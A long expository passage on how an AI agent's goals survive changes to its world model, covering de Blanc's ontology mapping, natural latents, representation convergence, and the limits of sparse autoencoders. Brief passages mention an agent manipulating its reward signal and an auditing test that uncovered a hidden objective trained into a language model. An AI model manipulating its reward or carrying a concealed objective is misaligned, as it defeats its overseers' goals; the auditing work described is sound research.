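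De Blanc rejects giving an agent a goal about its inputs alone, as AIXI has with its reward channel. Such a goal could avoid the crisis, because the agent's boundary with its environment never changes. But people want the agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

### A map from the new model to the old

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

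A programmer who understands the old model assigns a utility U to each of its states. To use U in the new model, the agent needs a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it translates to:

U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o)

De Blanc writes this as U∘φ. He wants φ to depend only on how the two models behave, whatever labels their states carry. If the models are nearly identical apart from their labels, φ should come close to a plain relabelling. He therefore adds a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other:

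φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The first expression reads from right to left. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of the action there, and translates the prediction back, which should give what the new model predicts directly. The second line requires a state and its translation to produce the same sensor readings. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in its sensor terms, so the matrices don't fit together. The version here follows his text.)

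A search program then adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch, which de Blanc measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an outcome is certain in one model and the translation gives it probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

### Five cells instead of four

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

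The search found several different solutions from random starting points. This is φ in the best of ten runs, with the utilities it gives for two goals:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
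| Utility if the goal was "third cell" | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The goal "right end" carries over exactly. It was an easy case, because the sensor picks out the right end in both models.

The new middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, so the map splits it almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. It can't map entirely to old cell 2, because a step left from old cell 2 leads to the left end, while a step left from the new middle cell leads to new cell 2. Unless the map back also spread probability over several cells, the translation would give the true outcome a probability of zero and incur an infinite penalty.

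Even the split predicts poorly. A step right from the new middle cell always leads to new cell 4, but the translation gives that outcome a probability of only about 36% and puts about 50% on the right end. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true for the two ends but not for the middle cell, which comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

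De Blanc doesn't work out the goal "third cell", but the last row of his matrix gives the answer. The agent goes to the fourth cell and values the third about half as much. Whether this is right depends on why somebody wanted the third cell. If they wanted it because it was next to the right-hand door, the fourth cell is the correct translation. If they wanted it because it had a power socket, the agent stops one cell too far. Neither model includes the door or the socket, so the matrices can't show whether the translation is right.

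The 0.496 is also odd because it averages over two old descriptions, neither of which fits. It doesn't reflect uncertainty about the agent's location, since the new model places the agent in cell 3.

### What the translated goal leaves out

Because U′ is a weighted average of old utilities, no new state can have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst. This matters when the old model merged things that the new one separates. Suppose the box crusher gets a new encoder that records cats. Its old model had one state for a crushed box, with a learned value of 0.45. The new model has two, one with a cat and one without. φ translates both into that single old state, so both get a value of 0.45. The machine still crushes a box with a cat in it, even though it can now detect the cat. To fix this, someone has to go back to the original penalty of −10 or write a new one.

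De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. The open question about sensors is serious here, because a new sensor helped the robots with the bottle and the wax. After such a change, A₀ and A₁ list different readings and can't be compared directly. An engineer could compare only the readings both models share, but then the new sensor, which was the reason for the change, would contribute little to the map.

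In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was too early to propose a specific algorithm, because choosing an ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions are swapped. That asymmetry seems defensible, since de Blanc treats each model's own predictions as the truth and the translated ones as approximations. But he doesn't show that another measure would lead to the same map, and it might not, since there are several local solutions even for five cells.

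### An agent that never leaves its old model

An agent may never face this crisis if its designers write its prior and its utility function in the same ontology. As one commenter pointed out in an online discussion of the problem, such an agent has no way to abandon that ontology, because new evidence only shifts probability between hypotheses that the prior already contains. If none of them fits, the agent models the world badly, but its utility function still applies.

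In the corridor example, suppose the agent can consider only corridors of four cells, but can also consider that its steps sometimes fail. Walking from the left end to the right end takes it four moves, instead of the three that a four-cell corridor should need. It might conclude that a third of its steps fail in the middle of the corridor. That gives the right average of four moves, with one to leave the end and 1.5 for each of the two remaining steps.

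This mistake does not harm an agent whose goal is "right end". An agent whose goal is "third cell" can walk to the right end and take one step back. In its model, steps away from an end never fail, so it is now certain that it has reached the third cell. It is actually in the fourth of five cells, the one de Blanc's map would have given, and it has no reason to suspect an error. The commenter made the same general point, that such a utility function may no longer correspond to the world as its designers intended.

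### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc's agent has to translate a goal from its own earlier model, while a system that serves people has to translate goals from theirs. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly functions of latent variables in their own world models. People care about trees, cars and each other, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. If X stands for the variables in a person's model, the person acts on an estimate of utility, E[u(X)], but wants u(X) itself to be high. For example, someone who cares about a stranger's happiness wants the stranger to be happy, even if that person never finds out whether the stranger is.

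Some of these variables may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that plans with this person's model will make bad predictions. If it plans with a better model, which has no ghosts, part of the person's utility function is undefined.

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures from several possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. A massacre in a remote country will appear in few of the pictures, and people will rank a world lower for it only if they notice it. The system may then learn that people want massacres kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions doesn't solve the problem either, because they would have to predict the consequences, and they lack the concepts to understand some actions. Wentworth gives the example of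 asking someone in premodern times about genetic engineering.

Behaviour reveals even less. Suppose a person's utility is f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃), and their choices affect only X₃. They make the same choices whatever f₁ and f₂ are. If X₁ is the happiness of people they will never meet or influence, observing their choices cannot show how much they care about it.

Wentworth thinks that many latent variables correspond to something real. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict others, so a system with very different concepts could still discover the pattern. The problem is telling which variables have real counterparts and what those counterparts are.

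A reviewer of the post noted how close this is to de Blanc's problem and proposed starting from a deliberately vague model that never changes. Every detailed hypothesis about the world must then come with a map into the vague model, and each detailed state gets the reward of the vague state it maps to. For the corridor, the vague model could have three states (left end, middle and right end), without specifying how many steps the middle takes. The four-cell and five-cell models both fit this exactly, so "right end" keeps its meaning in either, but "third cell" can't be expressed. A fixed vague model is still an ontological commitment, and if its author leaves out cats, no later hypothesis can bring them into the reward.

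### Concepts that are certain to translate

Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in another. In their study, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe X₁ and X₂, among other things. Alice wants a latent variable, Λ, that can be worked out from Bob's latent variable, whatever his is.

She can be sure of this if Λ meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

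Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either of two regions some distance apart, which is redundancy. Once we know it, we learn practically nothing more about the molecules in one region from the positions and speeds of those in the other, which is mediation. With two batches of flips of the same coin, a variable that copies the whole first batch mediates between them, but it isn't redundant, because nobody can work out the first batch's sequence of heads and tails from the second. The coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions, since 1,000 flips are enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

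Bob's variable determines Alice's, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose that for some value of Bob's variable, Alice's variable Λ could still be either hot or cold. Bob's variable is also a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value, and X₁ could indicate hot while X₂ indicates cold. This contradicts the redundancy of Λ, which means that the two observations always agree about it.

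No condition weaker than redundancy gives Alice the same guarantee. Bob's latent variable may be a copy of X₁ or X₂. If Alice's variable can be worked out from any latent variable Bob chooses, each observation alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely. She flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or more tails. The two batches nearly always agree, and knowing the second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

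*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, a later post about the same research, argues that an agent benefits from basing its goals on representations that keep working as its model changes. Temperature, which de Blanc's thermostat regulates, is a good candidate. If a quantum model predicts the same temperature readings for two regions of the gas and explains why they agree, something in that model must determine the temperature, even if the model doesn't represent atoms.

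The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that something, and natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each observation determines the same quantity and the observations are independent once we know that quantity. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions and divide the evidence into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and that Bob's latent variable fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

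Several of the systems described so far break these assumptions. The camera-only robot had no touch readings, so it didn't predict the observations that showed whether the bottle was full. A model that keeps only what predicts reward may not explain why its observations are correlated. Suppose two microphones near the box crusher both pick up scratching whenever a box holds a cat. The cat could then be an approximate natural latent across the two recordings. But if the crusher's encoder drops the cat, the latent state doesn't explain why both microphones pick up scratching. The theorem then doesn't apply to that latent state, and boxes with and without cats remain merged.

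### Do networks converge anyway?

Even without a guarantee, networks might learn similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do, and cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. If so, a goal might move from an old model to a larger one with little translation.

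The evidence has since become less clear. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when they have nothing in common. One such measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks relate a whole set of inputs to each other. For unrelated representations of width d tested on n inputs, the score is roughly d/n. With 1,000 inputs, widening both representations from 10 numbers to 100 raises it from about 0.01 to about 0.1.

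Deeper networks are also more likely to get a high similarity score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs to one network, so that they no longer matched the inputs to the other, and recomputed the score each time. They counted a real score only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Each input still tended to have the same neighbours, meaning the inputs closest to it, in both networks, but the distances between neighbours did not match.

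If that is right, some ways of stating a goal should survive a change of network better than others. A goal given by examples, such as "situations like these ten", depends mainly on which states are neighbours. A rule such as "stay at least 0.5 away from this latent state" depends on distances, and 0.5 could mean something quite different in the new network. This is an inference from the similarity scores, since Gröger and colleagues didn't transfer any goals.

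Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of the result. They show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in overall similarity, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that the neighbour measures and the global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

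Even if convergence is real, it may not be enough for a goal. The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares it to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures, but only because both animals already had a spine. Image classifiers agree with people about which photographs show apples, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier report a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the changes that fooled them became ones that people could understand. For example, the change that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and gave it spikes. Without this training, the classifiers had agreed with people on ordinary photographs but not on images found by deliberately searching for ways to fool them. A planner also searches deliberately when it looks for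 the state with the highest score on a learned concept, so it may find similar disagreements.

The post accepts natural latents as one source of convergence, but argues that they don't determine which abstractions a given learner will use. A defender of natural abstractions replied that nearly every learner faces the same main pressures, which are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that even agents with different senses should share many concepts. The defender guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not one of those concepts. If that guess is right, the argument for convergence is weakest for the concept that matters most when specifying values.

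### Teaching a model about new cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied both convergence and revision in a world small enough to check, made up of 5,075 real cities named with random numbers. Small language models learned to answer seven kinds of question about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, the angle formed by three, or whether one lies inside the area bounded by others. The models never saw the cities' coordinates, but for most of the tasks a simple probe could read them from a trained model.

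Models trained on different single tasks represented the cities quite differently. Training on two or three tasks made their representations much more alike, with CKA reaching about 0.85 in the later layers, even between models that had no task in common. The objections of Gröger and colleagues mostly don't apply here, because all the models had the same width and Park compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match. With 256 numbers per city and several thousand cities, chance would give a CKA of roughly 0.06.

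Park then took a model trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. These cities did not change the correct answer to any question about the old ones, so the model had nothing to unlearn. When it was trained on angles involving the new cities, it could largely use them in the other tasks too, but when it was trained on distances, it could use them only for distances.

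Distance questions also interfered with other training. Models trained on distance and a second task consistently did worse than models trained only on whichever of the two gave better results.

Park trained a probe on 4,000 of the old cities and used it to read the new cities' coordinates from the model. The probe located the new cities fairly well when the model had learned about them from pairs of tasks that didn't include distance, but its errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was one of the pair. A model trained on the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their position in mid-ocean didn't cause the larger errors.

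Suppose someone had used such a probe to write a rule for ships, such as "keep 200 kilometres away from every city". After an update that included distance questions, the rule would still be well defined and would work for the old cities, but it would protect the wrong areas of ocean around the new ones. De Blanc's agent finds that its goal has lost its meaning, but here every term in the goal remains, so nothing would alert anyone to the fault, and testing the rule on the old cities wouldn't reveal it.

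Park tested only six-layer networks with one architecture and doesn't know why distance had this effect. Of the tasks that a model could learn without the others, distance also had the representation that differed most from the rest, so such a difference might serve as a warning before an update. But this is a correlation, and Park doesn't claim that making the representations more alike would prevent the problem.

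## Sparse autoencoders: how a tool for reading models limits what it finds

Park could train a probe to read the cities' coordinates because Park already knew that cities have coordinates. Someone who doesn't know in advance which concepts a model represents needs a tool that produces candidate concepts. A common choice is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's internal vectors as combinations of simpler features. A person or a language model then names each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

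A sparse autoencoder is also a learned representation, so it has its own ontological commitments. Suppose an engineer trains one on the box crusher's latent states and finds no feature for cats. The crusher's encoder may have discarded the information about cats, or it may have kept it in a form that the autoencoder can't turn into a feature. If the engineer does find a feature that looks like "cat", it may reflect how the autoencoder divides things up, and a rule that uses it may have little effect on the machine. The autoencoder's ontology is easy to mistake for the model's. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a language model's sparse autoencoder features as representing "the model's atomic concept space".

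### A wide code with few active features

Let x be a vector from inside a network, such as a world model's latent state. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds an offset b, and applies a function g that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of fixed directions dᵢ, plus an offset c:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Each entry of z is a feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in x. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) expands vectors of 1,024 numbers from V-JEPA 2, a video encoder, into 16,384 features. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping the number of active features small. Some versions penalize active features. Others, called TopK, keep only the k largest features and set the rest to zero.

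Li and colleagues say this design assumes that each concept is one direction in the space of x, that concepts combine by addition, and that only a few are active in any one input.

### How the encoder selects the concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the choice of g adds further assumptions. Their argument starts from the scores v = Wx + b. Most encoders replace v with the nearest vector in some permitted set S, an operation called projection:

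g(v) = the vector π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, the simplest encoder, S contains every vector with no negative entries, so the scores (3, 1, −2) become (3, 1, 0). For TopK, the vectors in S must also have at most k positive entries, so with k = 1 the same scores become (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU, which keeps every score above a threshold, combines two projections.

The set S determines the shape of the region of inputs where a feature is active. If one feature is to stand for one concept, that region has to contain the inputs with the concept and leave out the others. The encoder can therefore give a concept its own feature only if the concept's inputs lie in a region of a suitable shape. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality:

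| Encoder | Where one feature is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In a group of wedges | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a stored example point | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

SpaDE, their own design, scores each feature by the distance from x to a learned point, then projects the scores onto the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1.

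A model with a single latent number shows how a concept can fail to get a feature. Suppose the number is −1 for cold water, 0 for mild and 1 for hot. A ReLU feature is active when wx + b > 0. It needs b > 0 to be active for mild water, and it needs w + b ≤ 0 and −w + b ≤ 0 to be inactive for hot and cold water. Adding the last two conditions gives 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first, so no ReLU feature can be active only for mild water. SpaDE can have a feature for mild water, with its point at 0.

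The ReLU code still contains the information. If one feature is active above −0.5 and another above 0.5, the water is mild exactly when the first is active and the second is not. The tool is biased against giving mild water its own feature, but it doesn't merge mild water with other temperatures. Someone who reads the features one at a time would still conclude that the model doesn't distinguish mild water.

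To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues trained all four encoders on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active for all of a concept and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on a cluster closer to the centre that no line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters.

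Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension, so a value of k that suited the smallest cluster described the largest badly. The other encoders used more features for the larger clusters.

The pattern also appeared in real networks, though less clearly. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE features matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU features did worse. On DINOv2's representations of photographs from ten classes, SpaDE had features that perfectly matched a few of the classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

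SpaDE's success is weaker evidence than the other encoders' failures, because its designers built it for the two properties they tested. All the tests also used mutually exclusive concepts. SpaDE can split a concept into overly narrow cases, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best tool for every purpose. They compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' disentanglement theorem, since in both cases the method's assumptions have to match the data.

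### Days of the week in a circle

Some concepts don't fit a single direction and instead lie on a curve or curved surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours on a curved surface. The model uses these arrangements. When the researchers gradually moved its internal vector from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of its answers also changed smoothly.

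Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle. A sparse autoencoder could describe every day with the same two features, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could instead have a separate feature for each day, which they call shattering. Dilution is the intermediate case, where many overlapping features are active around the circle and no small group of them describes it.

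The first test of this used 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, combined in a 128-dimensional space. Capture worked best when about four features were active at once. The second test used five types of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama, keeping only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of these captured the manifolds compactly. To represent calendar years, most used some features for particular last digits and others for the decade.

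A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while splitting one concept across several features. That splitting also explains why changing a single feature is often a poor way to control a model. For example, if the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Adding a full unit of "Thursday" to "Wednesday" gives a vector halfway between the two in angle but 1.8 times as long, which is well outside the circle where the model represents days.

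Bhalla and colleagues could partly recover the manifolds by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This method found manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and one nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions failed. They call regrouping a workaround because its results can only be as good as the features it starts from.

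Another approach is to replace each direction with a small block of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that visual concepts recovered this way typically have two to four dimensions. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied an ordinary sparse autoencoder and their block method to three world models for driving. On one of their two datasets, the ordinary autoencoder reconstructed 59% of the variance in the models' internal vectors, and the block method reconstructed 67%. For changes from one observation to the next, the figures were 33% and 46%.

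The block method had an advantage, because each tool could use 64 units per position and each of the block method's units was a block of four numbers. It also didn't consistently do best at identifying cars, traffic lights and the relations between them. Still, the ordinary tool captured only 33% of the variation over time, so someone who uses it to inspect a driving model might miss a concept such as "braking".

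### Strokes or digits?

Ordinary encoders compute all their scores in one step, which can cause errors when two concepts have similar directions. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0.8, 0.6) and "asleep" is (0, 1), and the encoder scores each concept by its inner product with x. A sleeping animal that isn't a dog has x = (3, 0.9). The scores are 3 for "animal", 2.94 for "dog" and 0.9 for "asleep", so an encoder that keeps the top two wrongly includes "dog" and drops "asleep".

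Matching pursuit, an older method, chooses one feature at a time. It picks "animal", subtracts 3 × (1, 0), and scores the features again on the remainder, (0, 0.9). Now "dog" scores 0.54 and "asleep" scores 0.9, so it picks "asleep", which makes the reconstruction exact. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder, MP-SAE, around this procedure.

The paper tests MP-SAE against three other designs on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, in which three of the eleven parent concepts have three children each. Two standard designs absorbed the parents' directions into the children's features. Matryoshka, a design meant for hierarchies, kept the levels separate but made sibling concepts look like opposites. MP-SAE recovered the whole structure, but it too failed when the siblings were very similar.

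The choice of tool can also change what someone concludes about a real model. CLIP is a network that represents pictures and captions in the same space. Standard sparse autoencoders trained on it learned mostly features that respond only to pictures or only to text, which suggests that CLIP has separate concepts for a photographed dog and the word "dog". MP-SAE learned many features that respond to both pictures and text.

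Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar disagreement among encoders trained on the same images of handwritten digits. The ReLU encoder's features looked like whole digits, while three other standard encoders learned pen strokes. MP-SAE learned both, and tended to use the digits first and refine them with strokes. Strokes and digits are both reasonable ways to describe handwriting, so the features alone can't show which of them another network uses.

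MP-SAE assumes that each feature explains something the earlier ones did not, which may work badly for a flat set of categories. It also never revises an early choice.

### Different seeds, different features

Retraining a sparse autoencoder can produce different features, so the features from one run are not simply a list of the model's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and counted a feature as shared if it had a match in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With 32,000 features on a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and about 35% appeared in only one of nine runs. Many of the features found in only one run had clear explanations, so any single run misses features that people would have found meaningful.

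The features that TopK encoders learned depended more on the random seed than those learned by ReLU encoders with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's vectors, not a full list of what the model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 96 runs on GPT-2, reports more agreement between runs. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the study used a smaller dictionary and compared only the decoder's directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

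Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the space in every run, so they were less random than they looked. Different runs seem to end up with different axes for that region, much as the disentangled models were equally good after a rotation. But the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so finding it in every run is less surprising than it would be for a small region.

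The small effect on prediction also doesn't make unstable features safe to ignore. They are active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so removing one has little effect on average even if it matters greatly when it is active. Most of the unstable features Gerasimov and colleagues examined represented word fragments and punctuation, but a feature representing a rare danger would also have little effect on the average.

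### How well random features do

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. Four sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance in this data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

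Gemma 2, a real language model, has no known directions to compare with, so the researchers instead compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on how easily a language model could explain their features. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model without changing others.

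The closest of these baselines was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Within that limit, each direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some direction at right angles to its starting point. When the directions were fixed, they still detected concepts as well as trained ones, but explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Training evidently achieves something that the explanation and detection scores mostly don't measure.

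Another check is to train sparse autoencoders on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this using language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the features had explanation scores similar to those of features from trained models. A feature that is active on legal citations may therefore reflect the input text and show little about what the model has learned.

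### Finding what nobody thought to look for

An imperfect dictionary can still be useful. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the disappointing results come from tasks where people already know the concept. In one evaluation of 113 such tasks, classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's vectors. This is unsurprising because the features are computed from those vectors and so can't contain more information.

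Sparse autoencoders do better when researchers are trying to find out which concept matters, for example when they ask what makes people click on a headline. Li and colleagues mention a test in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. One team found it quickly by checking which features were active when the model behaved in worrying ways, then looking at the training examples that activated the same features.

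Features don't have to be the model's own units to suggest what the model represents. For example, a feature for scratching noises might lead the engineer to suspect that the crusher's latent state records cats, which the engineer could then check with labelled boxes. A rule written on a feature needs a more reliable feature, because the rule has to hold in cases that nobody inspected.

### A theory that could fail

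Contrary to Paulo and Belrose, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suppose that models do have a true set of features. They assume that every internal vector is an exact sum of at most K "atomic" directions from a list of M. They prove that if all combinations of features occur, any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

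Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" to save space. To describe a tree alone, this person needs "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small for the full list. With the right sparsity, they should recover the most common atomic features, and larger dictionaries should add rarer ones. Features would then vary between sparse autoencoders without being arbitrary. The theory makes three predictions, which the researchers tested on two large text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features:

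| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one | About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 did |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis |
| Large dictionaries contain both broad concepts and their subtypes | Recovery was best at the two largest sizes |

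The last prediction is the boldest, because earlier work had found that broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. The broad feature for words beginning with "a" got worse at first as dictionaries grew, then recovered in larger ones. It no longer got worse when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so the splitting may have come from too strict a limit on active features.

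These results make it hard to dismiss the features as accidents of training. They don't settle the dispute about manifolds, because the theory assumes that concepts are directions and the experiments used only TopK encoders. Features could also persist because the encoder cuts every circle into similar pieces. The theorem guarantees recovery only for concepts that are common in the data, so a feature for something rare and dangerous might be among the last to appear.

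### When a feature belongs to the model

The best evidence would come from checks that each rule out one explanation. If a feature reappears with different seeds and training data, it is probably not an accident of one run. But 96 runs of TopK all rest on the same assumptions, so the feature should also reappear with encoders that assume a different geometry, such as SpaDE or MP-SAE. For a concept like the days of the week, the encoders should all recover the same circle, even if each divides it differently.

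A feature should also depend on what the model has learned. If nearly the same feature appears when the model has random weights and receives the same inputs, the feature probably comes from the inputs.

Changing the feature should also affect what the model does, and by more than an equally large change in a random direction would. Tao and colleagues changed selected blocks in a driving world model and prevented at-fault collisions in two simulated scenes, which shows that the blocks can influence driving. But they had chosen both scenes and used them in fitting. The evidence would be stronger if the same change prevented collisions in new scenes and equally large changes to other blocks did not.

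None of these checks helps when the autoencoder finds no feature. Three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed more than 90% of the directions known to be there, so an engineer who finds no cat feature still doesn't know whether the crusher's latent state records cats.

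## Tests for missing distinctions in a world model

An engineer who suspects that a world model ignores something can test for it directly, without first finding a feature for it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, begin by defining a complete model. They call a latent world model faithful if, after enough observations, it meets two conditions:

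- State sufficiency: two situations with the same latent state also have the same true state.
- Dynamics equivariance: predicting the next latent state gives the same result as carrying out the action and encoding what happens.

The first condition rules out all merging, but a model can fail it harmlessly, for instance by ignoring the colour of the tape on a box. The second condition is not enough by itself, because a constant encoder meets it.

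To test state sufficiency, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained probes to predict the simulator's true values, such as the angle of a pole, from each model's latent states. A low error on new recordings means the latent state encodes the quantity. A high error could mean that the model merges states that differ in that quantity, or only that the latent state encodes it in a form that would take a better probe to read.

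A powerful probe can also succeed when the model hasn't processed the text. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a decoder that follows short artificial stories and reports the state of the world after each sentence. It was right 98.1% of the time when it read a language model's internal vectors, and 98.5% of the time when it read only the current sentence's word vectors, before the model had processed them. The decoder could keep track of the events itself, so its accuracy shows little about what the language model tracks.

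### Comparing predictions with what happens

For the second condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recording, run the latent dynamics for H steps with the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the encoding z of what really happened:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

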